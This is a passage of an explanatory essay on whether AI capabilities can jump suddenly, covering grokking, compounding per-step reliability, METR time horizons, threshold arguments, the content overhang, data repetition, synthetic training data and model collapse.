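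*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It also notes that a model's behaviour and its internal mechanisms can change in different patterns, so a sudden change in behaviour doesn't necessarily mean that the mechanisms changed suddenly. Researchers can't yet say in general which jumps reflect a new mechanism.

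### Many small steps under a smooth curve

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, described an extreme case of sudden learning. They trained small networks on tables of results produced by simple mathematical rules, such as clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. A network could memorise the entries it had seen while doing no better than chance on the rest. Then, sometimes long afterwards, its score on the unseen entries rose to perfect, which the researchers called grokking.

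Grokking depends heavily on the training set-up. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, linked it to the overall size of a network's weights. A network can fit its training examples over a wide range of weight sizes, but it handles new examples well only in a narrower range. If its weights start too large, it can memorise the training examples quickly and then take a long time to reach the narrower range. Liu and colleagues produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it from the mathematical tasks where it was best known.

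Large language models differ in that they usually have more training text than they can fully learn. Still, Du and colleagues suggest that a model may master one pattern, such as addition, while it's still learning the rest. It could then grok particular skills without any unusual change in its average error.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) extends this idea by proposing that a model learns many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that some skills are useful far more often than others. Suppose the skill ranked *k* in usefulness accounts for a share of the error proportional to 1/*k*², so that the hundredth skill matters a hundredth as often as the tenth. If the model learns the skills in order of usefulness, the error remaining after *n* skills is roughly proportional to 1/*n*. Ten times as many skills leave about a tenth of the error, which is the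 smooth power law of the previous section, even though the model learns each skill all at once.

In this example, learning the 101st skill removes only about 1% of the error that remains after the first hundred, but a user who needs that skill would see the model go from useless to competent.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) found direct evidence of such hidden steps in small models. The researchers trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped examples by when its error on them fell. The groups matched the position of the digit the model was predicting. When the researchers also separated the effects of different directions of change in the weights, they found another group for carrying a digit to the next column. A similar analysis of English text also found interpretable groups.

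A smooth curve doesn't prove that there are steps underneath, though. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* acknowledges that gradual improvement seems typical of large language models and that a smooth underlying process might explain it more simply. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how error falls as networks grow, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with longer training.

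If capability consists of many separate skills, a jump in overall capability is less likely, because the steps in individual skills come at different times and average out. A broad jump would need many skills to arrive together, perhaps because they all depended on the same missing one. Du and colleagues' models might be a mild example, since they improved on four tests after reaching the same level of error. But the researchers suggest only that these tests were harder than the rest, and do not identify a shared skill.

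### Small mistakes on long tasks

Steady improvement can also have sudden effects without any new skill, because long tasks give a system many chances to fail. If a system gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, its mistakes are independent, and one mistake ruins the task, then its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*^*n*. Schaeffer and colleagues applied the same formula to long answers.

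To find the length at which the system succeeds half the time, set *p*^*n* equal to 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides. This gives *n* ln *p* = ln 0.5, and therefore:

**50% length = ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p***

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps | 50% length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
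| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

When mistakes are rare, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. As in the earlier example of step-by-step tasks, if the error rate falls by a steady percentage, this length grows exponentially, without a jump. But an employer who cares only about one 100-step task will see the system go from almost always failing to usually succeeding as accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99.9%.

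Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can hide these gains in reliability. They also tested models, giving each one a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary, so failures had to come from errors in carrying out the steps.

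Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time, but even the best of this group, with 32 billion weights, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones. They had hardly any advantage on the first step, so a standard short test would have shown little benefit from the extra size.

The experiment also showed that the formula's assumptions are wrong for many models, because their accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted mistakes into the record of the model's earlier answers. The more they inserted, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. A language model learns to continue text in the way it began, and a record full of errors evidently makes another error more likely. Larger models still had this problem, even those with more than 200 billion weights. But models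 that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

In another test, Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of numbers that each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models failed with more than six numbers. GPT-5, which reasoned first, managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 10,000 steps, and Claude's to about one in 2,000. Both would score almost 100% on a test of single additions, so that test would not show the fivefold difference in the length of task they could complete.

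Adding numbers is much simpler than most long jobs. Sinha and colleagues say that improving on their test is necessary but not sufficient for real-world success, where a system can choose among many actions and may be able to undo its mistakes. Their test also allows a model, in principle, to do parts of the sum in parallel. So the test supports the claim that small gains in reliability can compound, but it can't show how quickly they will do so in ordinary work.

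### Where the simple formula fails

The formula makes another prediction that can be tested on real tasks. The length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 ÷ ln *p*. Dividing this by the 50% length, ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p*, cancels out *p* and leaves ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or about 0.32. A system's 80% length should therefore be about a third of its 50% length, whatever its accuracy.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates both lengths for software tasks, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. The technology news site The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 289 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was only 27 minutes.

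A system that fails at a constant rate and has a 50% horizon of 289 minutes should complete about 94% of 27-minute tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, which has that horizon, completed about 80%, so it failed on these shorter tasks roughly three times as often as it would have at a constant rate.

The two measured horizons are further apart than the formula predicts. The tendency to repeat earlier mistakes can't explain this. If a system becomes less reliable as a task goes on, its success rate should hold up well at first and then drop quickly, which would bring the horizons closer together.

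A more likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If a system can't do 16% of tasks, however short, and makes mistakes at a constant rate on the rest, its success rate would be 0.84 × *p*^*n*. With a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, its 80% horizon would be 27 minutes, which matches METR's estimate. This calculation shows only that a moderate share of impossible tasks would be enough to produce the gap. Other mixtures of easy and hard tasks could fit equally well, and human working time may be a poor guide to the number of steps an AI takes.

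It also shows how differently two kinds of progress could affect the system. Suppose its developers fixed whatever made the 16% impossible but left its ordinary error rate alone. The 50% horizon would rise by only a third, to about 386 minutes, while the 80% horizon would rise more than fourfold, to about 124 minutes. A customer who needed reliable work would see a much larger jump than the more familiar 50% figure suggested. This is also a reason to be careful about claims that AI can "do" tasks of a certain length, since a system that succeeds half the time on five-hour tasks may still be too unreliable to leave alone with a half-hour one.

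### The last missing part

A system can also fail a task because it lacks just one of the abilities the task requires. Suppose a job needs five abilities, and the system uses four of them correctly 99% of the time but the fifth only 5% of the time. It will complete the job less than 5% of the time. Perfecting the first four abilities would barely change that rate, but raising the fifth to 95% would increase it to about 91%.

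*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this idea to AI as a whole. It suggests that general intelligence may depend on several factors, all of which have to be good enough before the whole works well. AI could already be strong in most of them and held back by one, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning. Fixing that weakness could sharply increase AI's practical ability. The article also uses human evolution as evidence for such thresholds.

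It uses a nuclear chain reaction to illustrate how a small change could matter so much. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one new neutron, but grows until something stops it if the average is slightly more than one. A little extra uranium can make the difference without changing the underlying physics. The analogy fits AI best where the output of one step feeds the next, as it would if AI systems built better AI systems. It fits less well when a system gains an ability it lacked. Adding memory, for example, might make a system much more useful without starting a chain reaction.

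If Anyone Builds It says nobody knows what the thresholds are or how far away they are. To reach one, AI might need to be only three or four times larger, or it might need a new design and another decade of research. This uncertainty is a good reason not to feel safe merely because current systems have obvious weaknesses, but it isn't evidence that a threshold is near. Developers have already made several threefold increases. The website's figures are about 1.5 billion weights for GPT-2 and, by an unofficial estimate, about 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, an increase of more than a thousandfold in four years.

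The website says thresholds are probable, but its main argument does not depend on them. It argues that AI much more capable than people would be deadly, whether it got there quickly or slowly. Thresholds matter because they would leave less time to respond, so waiting until AI was slightly better than people at everything could mean waiting too long.

In its discussion of uneven skills, AI Impacts answers the missing-part argument by pointing out that a machine doesn't have to replace a person in one go. People usually start using its strengths earlier and make up for its weaknesses themselves. AI Impacts uses the example of self-driving cars. By the time a car can handle every situation well enough to replace a human driver, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become safer when such cars arrive. But drivers already use computers to find their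 way, so self-driving cars won't bring a sudden improvement in navigation.

By the same reasoning, an AI with poor memory can keep notes and reread them, and one with poor judgement can ask a person to approve its decisions. Each workaround provides part of the benefit early, which leaves less to gain when the weakness is fixed. AI Impacts adds that one kind of system often replaces another without a large jump, so unevenness usually isn't enough to cause one.

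However, people can't borrow every strength of a machine. If a computer reacts very fast but can't drive safely, there's no way to give its speed to a human driver.

A small addition to an AI's abilities could greatly speed up its work. Suppose an AI works 100 times as fast as a person but still needs a person to do 10% of a job. The job gets done only about nine times as fast, because nearly all the time is spent waiting for the person. If the AI learned to do the last 10% as well, the job would go 100 times as fast, an elevenfold gain. But the gain would be sudden only if the AI took over that last part all at once. If the person's share fell from 10% to 5% and then to 1%, the job would go about 9, 17 and 50 times as fast, and people would see the change coming.

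Higher spending could also keep a threshold from causing a sudden jump in value for money. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times as useful when their bullets travel slightly faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but buyers would get little more for their money at first, because the new guns would be so expensive. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern. They brought a huge jump in explosive power for a given weight, but not obviously for a given cost. AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it in general.

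The argument also depends on developers being able to recognise the threshold beforehand. They know that their systems have poor long-term memory, so they can spend heavily on it, sell expensive early versions and improve them gradually. But they can't direct money towards a missing part that nobody has identified, so a sudden gain is more plausible in that case, especially if adding the part removes a delay that human helpers could not work around.

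## Learning from everything already published online

When Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, the ability to read was a good candidate for a missing part of this kind. Computers could copy and search billions of web pages but understood very little of them. Bostrom argued that a machine can become more intelligent by taking in knowledge, which he called content, as well as through better algorithms and hardware. A machine that read with human understanding at a computer's speed could quickly absorb the whole internet and become much more capable, even if nobody improved its design. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be very low at that point, because a little more effort would bring a large gain.

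The content overhang is the stock of human writing and data that an AI has not yet learned from. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* drew a stronger conclusion from this kind of reserve, arguing that a machine that already has advantages such as fast reading, and falls short of people only in the quality of its thinking, will be well ahead of them once its thinking is as good as theirs.

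### How much there is to read

Someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, every day for fifty years will read about 2.2 billion words. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model it released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, one of the largest training sets any company had disclosed by then. A token is about 0.8 of an English word, according to Villalobos, Ho and colleagues in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024). Llama 3's training data therefore came to about 12 trillion words, as much as 5,500 people could read at that pace in fifty years.

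| Text | Tokens | Fifty-year reading lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| Training text of Gopher | 300 billion | 110 |
| Training text of Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 510 |
| Training text of Llama 3 | 15 trillion | 5,500 |
| FineWeb, an open collection of cleaned web pages | 18.5 trillion | 6,800 |
| All web pages that search engines list (2024 estimate) | 510 trillion | 190,000 |

The FineWeb figure comes from *Repetition Mismatch* (2026). The last row is an estimate by Villalobos and colleagues, who started from about 250 billion pages in Google's index and about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens.

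Much of this text is repetitive or worthless. Villalobos and colleagues think that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making their models noticeably worse. If that and the central estimate of 510 trillion tokens are about right, Llama 3's training set was already equal in size to between 7% and 29% of the usable web text.

### Why the text did not stay unread

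Katja Grace, who wrote the reading group's guide, raised the main objection in 2014. She asked why a machine that could read very quickly and as well as a person would not have already read most of the internet while it was still learning to read well. Text costs little, and even a poor reader learns something from it, so developers would use it long before their machines understood it as well as people do. The first machine to read well would then have much less left to learn.

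A large stock of unread text would make a sudden breakthrough in reading more dramatic, but it gives no reason to expect one. A defender of the overhang could reply that a machine below some level of understanding might learn nothing from text, so the internet would stay untouched until a machine crossed that level. Another participant in the same discussion suggested this reply but also saw that it explains one jump by assuming another.

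Even if machines read much faster, AI may not improve much faster, because people still need time to design each new system. Suppose design takes two years and training takes three months. If training took an hour instead, a new system would arrive every 24 months rather than every 27. Capabilities would jump only if a new system learned far more from the text than the one before it, and that depends on the design.

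Other critics doubt that reading is enough. One participant in the reading group argued that fast reading gives a machine theoretical knowledge, while people learn most from practice, including their failures. A 2025 essay, *Why AI is accelerating, and why we have little time left*, similarly argues that a machine can't get tacit knowledge from the internet, because people acquire it by doing something and rarely write it down. For example, someone could read every book about car engines and still be unable to build an engine.

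Events have supported Grace on the main point. Language models learned to read by training on text that they could at first barely predict. Villalobos and colleagues found that training sets for notable language models grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year between 2010 and 2024, and the models' understanding improved as the training sets grew. Each new model usually starts from random weights and reads trillions of words within months, which looks much like what Bostrom described. But its predecessor had already read much of the same text, so the new model is ahead only by what it gains from the additional text, its size and a better training method. Developers used much of the content overhang gradually, before any machine could read as well as an educated adult.

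The doubts about practice have held up fairly well too. The essay's author has a doctorate in computational fluid dynamics and reports that AI now answers questions about the subject better than he can. Yet in 2023 GPT-4, which had probably been trained on most of the code on the internet, could answer many questions about code but could write only small pieces of it. He credits the later improvement to practice through reinforcement learning. Practice can be fast in programming, where a model can attempt millions of problems in parallel, but learning to repair engines requires real engines or a good simulation. The need for practice therefore limits sudden jumps in ability much more in some fields than in others.

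### What a better reader could still gain

A machine may have read a text without learning most of what it could have from it. If someone invents a much better way of learning, a new model could learn far more from the same internet, so the overhang argument is still viable.

Human learning suggests that training methods could still improve a lot. A highly educated adult has read at most about 2.2 billion words, while Llama 3 was trained on thousands of times as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because people also learn by looking, talking and handling things, and Llama 3 learned facts from many more fields than any person could study. But if even part of the difference comes from how well people learn, there is room for a much better method.

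Training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, which gives a rough way to size the resulting jump. A method that made each word twice as useful would equal about ten months of growth. A fivefold gain would equal just under two years, and a 5,500-fold gain nearly ten. So if a new method matched human efficiency by this generous comparison, and arrived in one step, it would almost reach the ten-year jump that AI Impacts considers rare. These are years of growth in the amount of text, and the gain on any particular test could be larger or smaller.

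### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to get more from a text is to go over it again. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much this helps by training models with 23 million to 361 million weights on web pages. They trained some models on the same text several times and others on fresh text, then calculated:

**Value of a repeated token = (F − U) / (D − U)**

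U is the number of tokens in the text, and D is the total number the model reads, counting repeats. F is the number of fresh tokens that would have produced an equally good model in a single pass. Suppose a model reads a billion tokens twice and ends up as good as one that read 1.9 billion fresh tokens once. The second pass was then worth 90% as much as reading another billion fresh tokens.

Chai and Xiong found that a second training pass over the same text was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as training on an equal amount of fresh text. Later passes were worth less. For models trained on up to 20 tokens per weight, repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after four or five passes. For models trained on 300 tokens per weight, their average value fell to half after about ten passes.

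Repeating the training text too many times made some models worse. Among the models trained on repeated text that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single-pass model, about a quarter ended up worse than if they had stopped after one pass. This is overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of its training text instead of patterns that apply elsewhere. For a text of half a billion tokens, they predicted that a model with 164 million weights trained for 5.3 passes would do best. Within the range they studied, using more compute for a larger model or more passes would make the result worse.

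How well repeated text substitutes for new text also depends on the subject. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) kept the total amount of text from a given subject constant while replacing some of the new text with repeats. Repeated mathematics text was largely as useful as new mathematics text. Using each Wikipedia article twice did only modest harm, but heavier repetition made the models substantially worse. A plausible reason is that mathematics uses the same methods over and over, while an encyclopedia consists mostly of separate facts, so replacing new articles with repeats gives the model fewer facts to learn.

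### Spending more computing power on each word

Overfitting depends heavily on the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could become with only 200 million tokens of text but unlimited compute. With the usual method, larger models eventually became worse. They then increased weight decay, which constantly pulls a model's weights towards zero and so discourages memorisation. With enough weight decay, about 30 times the standard amount for the largest models, bigger models kept getting better.

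They gained more by training a group of models, called an ensemble, from different random starts and averaging their predictions. Models that start differently tend to learn different patterns, so together they capture more of the text than any one of them does. The researchers extrapolated to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, and estimated that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. On mathematics text, ensembles trained on 4 billion tokens did better than the standard method trained on the full 73 billion.

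*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for dividing a limited compute budget between model size, passes over the text and the number of models. The text contained only 100 million tokens. An earlier method reached its lowest prediction error, 3.35, with about 10^19 operations and got worse with more. The new method reached 3.27 with the same compute and kept improving with more, falling below 3.20 with ten times as much, though these gains were modest.

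The largest improvement comes from *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), which also used 100 million tokens. The researchers repeatedly saved copies of a model during training, trained later copies to learn from the one before, and combined the predictions of the most useful ones. After 960 passes in total, the combined system had an error that a standard method would have needed about 12.9 times as much text to match. But with 256 passes, a simple ensemble had already achieved a tenfold improvement and the new method about a twelvefold one, so almost four times as many passes added very little.

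A hundred million tokens is less than two years of reading at eight hours a day. The system learned much more from this text than language models usually do, but it had still acquired rather little knowledge. Even after 960 passes, it answered only 49% of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing would score about 25%.

These methods replace missing text with extra compute, so they don't make the overhang quick to exploit. Going over a text 256 times takes 256 times the compute of a single pass by the same model. If the compute behind leading models grows fourfold a year, that increase takes four years. Developers can start with a few extra passes over their best text and do more as compute becomes cheaper, so the gains should be gradual. Kim and colleagues predict that their approach will keep its advantage with larger amounts of text.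 But a fivefold or twelvefold gain may not carry over unchanged, because Llama 3's training set was 75,000 times the size of the one in their main experiment.

### Rewriting texts and connecting them

Rewriting gives a model the same material in different words. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a language model rewrite web documents in the style of Wikipedia, up to 32 times each. They trained a new model on the originals and the rewrites together, then tested it on ordinary web text. Adding the rewrites helped as much as having 1.48 times as much original text, but the benefit had almost stopped growing by the 32nd version.

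The figure rose further, to 1.64, when the researchers placed all the versions of a document one after another, ending with the original. They reached 1.80 by splitting each document into parts and inserting explanations of how each part led to the next. These explanations can state the reasoning that an author left out.

But the rewriting model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, had been trained on far more than the 200 million tokens in the experiment, so some of the gain may have come from knowledge it added. The researchers argue that this can't explain the whole gain, and that the approach could also work with a rewriting model trained only on the same text, but they didn't test this by training one from scratch. Repeated training on AI output can also degrade a model.

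A better reader might also combine two texts to learn something that neither contains alone. Suppose a nutrition paper reports that a compound lowers the level of a protein, and a heart disease paper reports that high levels of the same protein damage blood vessels. Together they suggest that the compound might protect the heart, but if the two groups never read each other's work, nobody may have noticed. The internet could contain many such connections, which would make the content overhang larger than the information in each text added together.

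Ordinary training isn't well suited to finding them, because the model mostly learns to predict each document from its own earlier parts. *LinkBERT* (2022), an early attempt to change this, put linked documents side by side during training and had the model predict how they were related.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*. They first trained a model to learn how documents in a collection relate to one another, then used it to write many new documents, and finally trained on the old and new documents together. The model typically took a central idea from an original and wrote about it in a different way, rather than just rephrasing the text. They tested the method on a model with 3 billion weights and up to a trillion tokens, a much more realistic scale than the experiments with a few hundred million, and report strong performance against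 models trained with the same compute.

This is good evidence that ordinary training misses useful relations between documents, but much weaker evidence that a model better at finding them would suddenly make many scientific discoveries. Recognising that two articles share an idea is easier than finding an important connection that specialists have missed. Even a correct guess about the protein would need an experiment to confirm it, and experiments take time however fast the model reads.

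### When the supply of text runs short

Developers have a strong reason to look for better methods, because new text is becoming scarce. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended a balance between model size and training text in which four times the compute calls for about twice the text. Training compute has been growing about fourfold each year, while Kim and colleagues (2025) put the growth of web text at only 3% a year.

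Villalobos and colleagues estimated when the two trends would meet. After removing low-quality text and allowing for several passes over the rest, they calculated that the public web held the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets in 2024 contained roughly 10 trillion. At 2.4 times a year, they would grow fortyfold in a little over four years, reaching the limit in 2028. The researchers' more detailed model also gives a median of 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. The date would be about a year earlier if developers trained smaller models on more text than is usually recommended, as many do to make the finished models cheaper to run.

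Later papers sometimes overstate the certainty of this estimate. Baron and colleagues cite it as a prediction that training sets would match the stock in 2026, but that is only the earliest year in the range. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect that after 2028 new internet data will arrive too slowly to keep AI improving even at its present pace. Their only source for this is Villalobos and colleagues, so their forecast isn't independent confirmation.

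Other supplies of text would help less than their size suggests. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion tokens that search engines can't reach. Adding them would increase the total stock to about 3 quadrillion, but would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half because demand grows so fast. Using private messages would also seriously violate privacy, and the text is scattered among competing companies. Paying people to write isn't practical either. Ten million people writing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

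Progress could continue even if developers run short of text. Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to get round the limit through better learning methods, other kinds of data and text written by AI. Chan and colleagues point out that progress in mathematics and programming already relies on reinforcement learning. A shortage could still slow improvement in fields where checking an answer is difficult or expensive.

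A sudden release of the remaining overhang is also less likely because companies can see the shortage coming years ahead, which gives them a strong incentive to adopt partial improvements as soon as they find them. A twofold gain one year and another the next would extend the existing trend. A jump would require a very large improvement that researchers had missed despite looking for it, and enough spare compute to apply it quickly.

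### Keeping up with new research

A model's weights don't include anything published after its training, and updating them is hard. *Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes teaching a trained model new knowledge from a small, specialised collection of text as "highly data-inefficient". A fact that appears in only one new paper may leave hardly any trace in the weights, whereas a person might remember it after reading the paper once. Yang proposes using AI to turn the small collection into a much larger and more varied one before training on it.

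Developers can give a model a search tool instead of retraining it. The model can then find a new paper on the day it is published, read it as part of the current request and use it to write an answer. Because its weights stay the same, the model needs saved notes or another search to use the paper in a later request.

Such a system could read far more than any specialist. If researchers in a field publish 100 papers of 10,000 words each day, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 67 hours to read one day's output. A machine could read all of it and compare each paper with older work in other fields. But new research arrives gradually, so a system that keeps up with it never has a large backlog to absorb at once. It might connect the nutrition paper with the heart disease paper on the day the second one appears, years before a specialist would have noticed, but then have to wait for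 someone to test the compound.

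## When AI systems learn from what AI systems produce

A language model trained only on its own writing would have nothing new to learn from, because everything in that writing came from its own weights. Whether training on AI output helps or harms depends on what is added or removed between rounds. When people publish AI text online, it enters later training sets along with whatever they corrected or added. When developers use AI to make training data, they can throw away the bad parts. And when copies of a model do jobs, they could learn from the results and share the lessons with every other copy. Most of the worry about AI text concerns the first case, while most of the hope for rapid progress concerns the other two.

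### How copying loses information

In the simplest loop, nothing new gets in at all. Take a bell curve, such as the spread of adult heights, and draw 100 numbers from it at random. Fit a new bell curve to those numbers, draw another 100 from the new curve, and keep going. The variance, which measures how wide a curve is, equals the average squared distance from the mean. Any 100 numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance comes out 1% too small on average. Each round starts from the previous round's curve and loses another 1%:

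**Expected variance after n rounds = 0.99^n × original variance**

| Rounds | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers a round | 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 numbers a round | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

Statisticians often correct for the 1% loss by dividing by 99 instead of 100. This keeps the average variance over many runs constant, but only because a few runs become much wider while most get narrower. A typical run still keeps only about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds. Outside information helps far more. If half of each round's 100 numbers came from the original curve, the expected variance would settle at about 99% of its starting value, even without the correction.

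Text loses rare items in a similar way. If a fact appears in one sentence out of 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 sentences has about a 37% chance of missing it. A model that learns only from a sample without the fact can't pass it on, so all its successors lose it too.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process model collapse. Models first lose rare items, and later their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data. Besides chance in sampling, the researchers identify two other sources of error. A model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and its training method may introduce distortions.

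They tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, after training it further on Wikipedia articles. The model wrote continuations of passages from those articles, the next generation was trained on these continuations, and so on. Later generations produced more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, along with some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the fifth generation wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

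The way the models generated text probably made the losses worse. They searched for highly probable continuations instead of choosing words at random according to their probabilities, which tends to remove unusual text even before the next round of training.

### Keeping the original text

The next generation of real models won't have to learn only from the last one's output, because the older text still exists. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether keeping older text helps by training sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous training set, prediction error rose from one generation to the next. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, error stayed level or fell. Error still rose, though more slowly, when later models were given equally large training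 sets made entirely of new AI stories, so the growing amount of text doesn't fully explain the difference.

They also proved why keeping the data helps in a much simpler system, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If *e* is the error of the first model, the expected error after *n* rounds is:

**Replacing the data: e × n**

**Keeping all the data: e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)**

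After 100 rounds, the first error is 100 times its starting size, while the second is only 1.63 times its starting size and can never exceed 1.65 times. In the second case, each new batch is a smaller share of the total data, so its mistakes matter less. The limit holds even though the original data make up only 1% of the total by round 100.

Keeping the data doesn't give complete protection. In a test with pictures of faces, it slowed the rise in error without stopping it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. The analysis in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds harm even from small proportions of AI-generated data, and *Context Collapse* (2026) puts that proportion as low as 0.1%.

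These results conflict less than they seem to. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error would grow without limit, while the harsher analysis concerns whether a model trained on mixed data can keep improving as the data grow, as it would with real data alone. A model could stop improving even if its error never grew without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, so researchers sometimes looked at the same chart and disagreed about whether a model had collapsed. For the pace of AI progress, stalled improvement matters more than sudden failure, because it would make the returns to more training text even smaller than the usual scaling laws predict.

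Schaeffer and colleagues consider catastrophic collapse unlikely because companies keep their old data, add new human writing and improve their filters. In a simple model where sampling is the only source of error, they calculate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. That calculation leaves out the other two sources of error, which more data may not fix. They still expect models to lose some rare knowledge, though they can't say how much or how quickly.

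*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for AI detectors' errors. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites, such as the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least connected, which mostly belong to small businesses, local groups and individuals. A developer who favours well-connected sites will therefore collect less AI text than the average suggests.

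Those figures also include pages that people wrote and AI only polished. A hairdresser who asks a chatbot to tidy up her price list still publishes prices that only she could supply. The more people check AI text and add to it before publishing, the less this loop resembles the shrinking bell curve.

Researchers still disagree about how serious a threat collapse is. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, warn that even a small share of AI-generated data can start a collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible. That may be true for a damaged model that keeps learning from itself, but a developer who still has the original text can train a new one. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, provided the other model has a stable source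 of data. Telling good sources from bad is harder in practice, and according to *SynthSentry* (2026), earlier studies of collapse offer no procedure for judging an unlabelled collection of text.

So the first loop is more likely to slow progress than to reverse it suddenly. Companies also test new models before releasing them, and can go back to an older dataset if the results are poor.

### Making training data on purpose

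Developers have much more control over text they generate themselves. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion weights, to compare several kinds of generated text. Some models learned from web pages that an AI had rewritten more clearly or turned into questions and answers. Others learned from "textbooks" that the AI had written about topics from web pages.

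Training only on rewritten pages was no faster than training on ordinary ones. But with larger amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same prediction error five to ten times as fast as ordinary text alone. Training only on the textbooks gave notably worse results. A mixture with one-third textbooks eventually beat web text alone, but a mixture with two-thirds did not. The rewritten pages may have worked better because a rewritten page keeps information from its original author, while a textbook depends much more on what the AI had already learned.

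If it arrived all at once, a five- to tenfold speed-up would equal about one and a half to two years of progress, at the earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the necessary compute by two-thirds a year. However, Kang and colleagues compared the mixtures with unfiltered web text, and leading developers already filter theirs, so they have less to gain. The experiment also covered only one round, and using a larger model to do the rewriting didn't necessarily produce better training data, which makes it less likely that each new model will write much better training data for the next.

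### When a checker can recognise success

Filtering can do more when it separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model solves a difficult mathematics problem on 5% of its attempts, and a program can check the answer. If the model makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.4% (1 − 0.95^100). The developer can then train the model to produce attempts like the successful ones more often. Although the model wrote every solution, the checker added new information by identifying which were right.

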